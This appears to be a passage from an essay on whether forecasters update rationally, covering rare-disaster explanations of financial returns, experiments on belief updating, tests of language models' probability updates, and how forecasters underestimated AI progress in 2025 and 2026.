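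Burnside and colleagues admit that they can always find some loss and some value of M′ that fit the profits. They therefore looked for the same disaster in the stock market. Buying shares in the S&P 100 index with borrowed money earned 6.87% a year, but the same strategy hedged with options against any fall lost 4.79%. These returns imply a loss of 18.8% in the disaster and a factor of 68. They take the similarity between 68 and 93 as support for their explanation. But the 93 has a standard error of 47.5, so almost any factor below 188 would have been statistically compatible with it.

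Even if the explanation is right, it justifies the traders' behavior better than it would justify a forecaster's errors, because an average forecast error gives a loss no extra weight for being painful. With a 0.14% chance of losing 2.16%, the disaster lowers the true average profit by about 0.003 percentage points a month, compared with the 0.25% that the trade earned. Someone who had forecast a profit of zero could attribute only about 1% of their error to the disaster not happening. Option prices also can't show that the traders' fear was justified, because the people who trade options may share it.

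### Thousands of companies and too few stars

If currency forecasts allowed for a crash that never happened, that one event can explain their errors in every month of the record. This explanation is less credible when the forecasts cover thousands of separate cases, because rare events should then occur at about the forecast rate.

*Is IPO Underperformance a Peso Problem?* (Ang, Gu and Hochberg, 2006) studied 4,843 American companies that listed their shares between 1970 and 1996. In the five years after listing, the companies' cumulative returns fell 23 percentage points behind an index of shares on the main exchanges. Investors might say they were hoping to find the next Microsoft, and that fewer companies like it appeared than anyone could reasonably have expected.

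Ang and colleagues illustrate the rational explanation with a population in which 2% of companies beat the market by 70%, 70% match it and 28% trail it by 5%, so the average difference from the market is zero. If only 1% of the companies in a sample are big winners and 29% trail the market, the sample average is −0.75%. With 4,843 independent companies, however, we would expect about 97 big winners, and a sample with only 48 would be five standard deviations below that.

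Nobody knows how common or how successful star companies should have been, so Ang and colleagues used the version of the rational explanation that best fitted the data. In their model, each company moves between a star state, an ordinary state and a poor state, and returns relative to the market must average zero in the long run. In the main version, companies were in the star state 2.1% of the time, during which they beat the market by an average of 22.7% a month. Ang and colleagues simulated samples from the model, allowing for companies that left the stock market, and none of the resulting distributions came close to the real shortfall.

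The model assumes that companies' outcomes are independent, which makes the rational explanation look less credible than it is. Companies often list during the same boom and suffer in the same slump. If the 4,843 listings carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, a sample would have half the expected number of stars or fewer about 24% of the time.

Rejecting that explanation also doesn't prove that investors were irrational. Bossaerts and Hillion found that investors in new listings started with mistaken beliefs but mostly updated them correctly. Ang and colleagues cite other research in which the shortfall disappears when new listings are compared with companies of similar size and ratio of book value to share price.

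An evaluator can apply the same idea to an AI system by adding up the probabilities it gave to many rare events. If the total is λ and the events are independent, the chance that none happens is about e^(−λ), which is 5% for a total of 3 and 0.25% for a total of 6. This test is more informative when the forecasts cover unrelated subjects. The absence of a banking crisis can explain why none of the events in twenty forecasts about banks happened, but not why none happened in a hundred forecasts about hurricanes and satellite launches.

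### Experiments with known probabilities

People can still argue about what the right probabilities were in all of these cases. An experimenter can settle the argument by setting them.

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and drew one card, and participants stated the probability that it had come from each deck. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a bonus. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward, and the experimenters varied how strongly a card pointed to one deck. If the more likely deck is the right one with probability ρ, the strength of the evidence is

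S = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

A participant who follows Bayes' rule answers ρ. The participants' average answers instead implied a strength of about

0.88 × S^0.76

This formula gives an answer of 83% when the card was right 90% of the time, and 53% when it was right 52% of the time. People therefore inferred too little from strong evidence and too much from weak evidence, with the switch at a card accuracy of about 64%. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative.

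An error of one percentage point per clue can add up, because much real news consists of weak clues. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and sees ten more favourable clues than unfavourable ones, each right 52% of the time. The correct probability is 69%, but a forecaster who misjudges every clue as the formula implies would reach 78%.

A disaster that didn't occur can't explain the participants' errors, and a distrustful prior doesn't explain them well. Someone who suspected that the cards were less informative than the experimenter said would move too little after weak evidence as well as strong. People weren't avoiding 50% as an answer either, since 96% of them gave it when the two decks were identical. A second experiment, with another 500 people, varied the starting probability between 1/4 and 1/2 and found the same pattern.

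Augenblick and colleagues have a more sympathetic explanation. People usually know which way a card should move their beliefs but can estimate its strength only roughly, so they adjust that estimate toward a middling value. The effect was larger for people whose answers were more erratic and for people with less practice. When someone's estimate is noisy, this adjustment can be the best available response. But one can defend the participants' reasoning this way only by conceding that they were poor at judging evidence, and anyone using their forecasts would still want to correct for this.

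### From cards to basketball and markets

Because a card task resembles a maths exam, Augenblick and colleagues also tested 500 basketball fans. Each fan saw the score and time left in an imaginary game, along with the leading team's chance of winning, then updated that chance after each of four attempts to score. The benchmark was a calculator based on years of real games. A basket matters much more near the end of a game than in the first quarter, but the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the benchmark weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

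Market prices showed a similar pattern. In about 260,000 sporting events on Betfair, prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end. For basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, as it did for the fans. Averaging over whole games hides this, which helps explain why Betfair's overall ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was so close to 1.

In S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2018, the switch came about ten trading days before expiry. Augenblick and colleagues regressed average movement on the average reduction in uncertainty, which should give a slope of 1 if traders update rationally. The slope was 0.68, apparently eight standard errors below 1, but the 955 options periods overlap heavily. If they contained only as much information as the 55 or so separate 100-day periods in the data, the slope would be about two standard errors below 1.

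A theory that allows both over-inference and under-inference could become as hard to refute as the missing-disaster explanation, unless it predicts where each should appear. Augenblick and colleagues made such a prediction by simulating games with the values from the card experiment. The simulations produced too much movement early and too little late. But they explain only in general terms the middling strength toward which people adjust, and the exponent fell from 0.76 to 0.41 for the basketball fans, so the theory predicts the shape of the error in a new setting much better than its size.

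### The same kind of test for language models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* gave twelve language models ten questions about beliefs, taken from classic psychology experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Telling the models to act as rational investors helped slightly. These models are now far behind the best current models. Some of the questions have been famous since the 1970s, so a good score may partly reflect memory. According to Akke and colleagues, the study also found that language models over-react to weak signals, as people do.

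A model's answers are harder to defend as rational when they change with the order of the evidence. For any given prior, Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tracked how likely models were to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. The larger models' probabilities were moderately correlated with the correct ones. But every model's answers depended on the order, even when the prompt told it to follow Bayes' rule. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply. The best remaining defense is that order can be informative in a trial, because lawyers choose what to present first.

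Models can also get worse at updating as a task goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used games with hidden information, including a version of poker, in which the researchers could calculate the correct update after each move. They measured the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones. For the models' internal beliefs, the correlation started high but fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of more complex ones. Correlation misses some errors, since a model that always updated twice as far as it should would still get a perfect score. But a model that starts well and gets worse evidently has the ability to update, so its later errors are hard to attribute to its prior.

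How the evaluator asks for a probability can distort all of these results. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that a model's stated beliefs may collapse to the extremes or cluster at round numbers. Suppose the right answer is 52% and a model that rounds to multiples of five says 55%. The evaluator would calculate that the model treated the evidence as 2.5 times as strong as it was. If the model said 50%, it would seem to have ignored the evidence. Tests with weak signals therefore need answers to at least one decimal place, and enough of them to average out the rounding.

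### Do these tasks resemble real forecasting?

AI forecasters seldom face questions about decks of known composition, and the history of the card experiments gives this objection some support. A survey of 21 earlier papers found that people mostly infer too little from evidence, while financial markets seemed to over-react. The papers used only cards that indicated the right answer at least 60% of the time, so they did not test the weak evidence that dominates daily news. An evaluator who tests a language model only with clear evidence could make the same mistake.

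Passing a card test is particularly weak evidence for a language model, because the model may recognise a textbook problem and apply the formula, whereas a forecaster reading the news has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is. Failing the test is more informative, because the problem seems to persist in more natural tasks. The basketball fans were less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the card players were, and Akke and colleagues' models over-reacted to real laboratory results.

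The basketball experiment suggests a better test for AI forecasters. An evaluator could take thousands of completed loans, show a system each borrower's early payments, and ask for the probability of default before and after each new piece of information. The evaluator could then compare these probabilities with the actual defaults, and could choose both weak and strong evidence to show the system. Removing names and dates would make it harder for the system to recall the outcomes. If the loans came from many years and regions, the data would also include the rare crises that a defender of the rational explanation might otherwise say were missing.

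## Were the forecasters who underestimated AI progress irrational?

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to judge than answers about cards or loans, because nobody knows the right probabilities and events have played out only once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

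| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

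FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of very hard programming problems. The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the best AI completes 80% of the time.

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts for a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, and was more optimistic than most of its members. By Todd's count, three of the five formal forecasts fell within their stated ranges and two were much too low. If each range was meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26% of the time, even if the questions were independent, so Todd's record is weak evidence of bias.

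The groups have a longer record. In 2022, the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
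| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the results were independent, the chance of all four happening was about 3 in 100,000. But the results were far from independent, because general advances in language models drove all of them. With the strongest possible correlation, the chance of all four would have been 2.3%, the same as the chance of the least likely one. For the experts, the two figures are 0.2% and 8.6%. The superforecasters' beliefs therefore look doubtful either way, but how doubtful depends on a correlation that nobody has measured. The figures also don't show whether those beliefs came from a poor starting point or from misreading the news.

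### Was a better forecast available?

The best evidence of an avoidable error comes from a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% around the start of 2025, so Todd's forecast implied that progress would slow sharply.

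Todd says the forecasts were rushed and admits a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%.

The 421 forecasters were unusual in that most had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they overestimated some results and underestimated others. They forecast a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, where the actual score was 80.9%, and 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where it was 82%. They expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion, but they also expected public concern about AI to rise far more than it did.

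Extrapolating the trend would have been a good strategy, but the trend wasn't always clear from the data. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 expected FrontierMath to gain as much in log-odds in 2026 as it had in 2025. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 96% if the forecaster measures the 2025 gain from 2%, the best score when the survey opened, and 60% if they measure it from the 24% that o3 scored soon afterwards.

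Todd gives a similar reason for forecasting too slow a pace. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. Like Lewis's currency traders, a forecaster who hedges this way errs in one direction until the evidence is clear. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards, as we would expect from someone who was learning.

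The evidence in 2025 was also mixed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, with AI perhaps completing eight-hour tasks half the time by that August, and this hadn't happened.

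The same defence is weaker by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The horizon would reach 3.5 hours by then if it doubled every 210 days, and 5.6 hours if it doubled every 135 days, Greenblatt's figure. Both medians therefore matched the old pace, although the faster one had already lasted more than a year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

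Panelists may not have calculated anything like this, and one benchmark can't establish a general habit. But the surprises had been public for years. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". The Forecasting Research Institute published its own findings on the 2022 forecasts in September 2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions those findings while reporting another set of low medians. There, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

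A simple trend line did well elsewhere too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended past scores in a straight line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute found likely parity in July 2026. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat trend extrapolation or a rule that always predicted no change. The institute cautions that these two methods did well partly because many of the 38 resolved questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

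### Were the more accurate groups better forecasters?

Experts saw largely the same public evidence as superforecasters and gave the four AI results higher probabilities. They may have read the evidence better, or they may have had a general optimism that happened to be right about AI. In the same tournament, both groups expected too much from climate technology, and the experts expected more. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the outcome was $7.50. These were experts on different subjects, so perhaps people tend to expect too much of their own field. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

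It is also unclear whether superforecasters consistently expect slow AI progress. In the 2026 survey, their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

Company leaders had information that nobody else did, including results from unreleased models, so their accuracy doesn't show that outsiders misused public evidence. How accurate they look also depends on which forecasts you count. Todd suggests that if you had expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months, you would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions", and four of the five settled by September were misses, all too optimistic. Choosing the loudest predictions probably favours extreme ones.

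The AI 2027 scenario, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated the overall pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later analyses raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

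The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. With so many people making predictions, a few would be right by luck, and we can't tell from one success whether Schmidt was one of them. The surveyed researchers' errors also all depended on a single outcome.

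### Did earlier revisions predict later ones?

If forecasters under-react to news about AI, their revisions should tend to continue in the same direction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists the dates by which Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

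| Forecaster | Moving earlier | Moving later, 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, from 2018 | 2070, 2050, 2030, 2029, 2027 | 2028, end of 2029, 2030, December 2030 |
| Lifland, from 2021 | 2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032, 2031 | 2033, 2035 |

Both then moved earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the AGI medians about 1.5 years earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a smaller change. At the same time, the AI Futures Project began forecasting on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so part of that change may come from clarifying the question.

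Excluding updates that left the forecast the same, Kokotajlo's changes went in the same direction as the previous change 8 times out of 10, and Lifland's did so 7 times out of 9. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, at least this many matches would occur about 5% of the time for Kokotajlo and 9% for Lifland. The two results can't be combined as if they were independent, because the two men work together and share a model. One change of mind announced in stages would also count as several changes. The earliest dates in Kokotajlo's series are reconstructed from the probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040.

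The pattern would have been hard to use. Someone who expected Kokotajlo's next revision to be half as large as his last, in the same direction, would have predicted in November 2020 that his next median would be 2020. Anyone who predicted only that the direction would stay the same would have been wrong in February 2025, when his median began moving later, and in April 2026, when it moved earlier again.

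Medians are also a poor test of the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 49% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 51% chance of arriving in 2060, so their median is 2060. News that settles the question will either leave the median at 2060 or move it to 2030. The median should therefore fall by about 15 years on average, even though the forecaster is rational.

The probability of AGI by a fixed date doesn't have this problem. In 2021, Lifland gave transformative AI somewhat more than a 10% chance by 2036. By mid-2024 his AGI median was 2035, which implies more than 50% by 2036 if we treat the two milestones as the same. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%, so Lifland's revision, though large, is unremarkable.

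The institute's panel provides a broader check. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most panelists changed their rating by one level or less, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more. With ratings from only two dates, we can't tell whether one revision predicts the next.

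The most dramatic revision came in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

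An outcome given a 4% chance is a notable surprise, but METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the August forecasts look much better if the speed-up was near the bottom of that range. Lifland and colleagues suspect their model has faults but have not firmly identified them. Abandoning a faulty model within three months seems more responsive than stubborn.

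Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a more specific mistake of this kind. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now puts the ratio at around 20.

### Do fast benchmarks mean that AGI is close?

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland crucially disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards machines that can do every job. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real work. A forecaster who thought benchmarks revealed little for this reason could have expected a score of 94% on FrontierMath and still expected AGI to take a long time.

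The scored forecasts don't refute that position. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Revenue is harder for this side to explain, because it suggests that people find the models useful as well as impressive. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A year later, with xAI included, the total was $30.4 billion.

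Nor did accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions go with any particular view of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

Most forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores and revenue in 2025 and 2026. The panel's forecasts of the time horizon are the best evidence of under-reaction, because the faster trend was already public. In the cases of Todd, Kokotajlo and Lifland, learning about an uncertain pace explains the record at least as well as bias does. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Well before then, the institute could test how its panel updates by asking every few months how likely AI is to pass a fixed score by a fixed date, and how likely the current pace is to continue.
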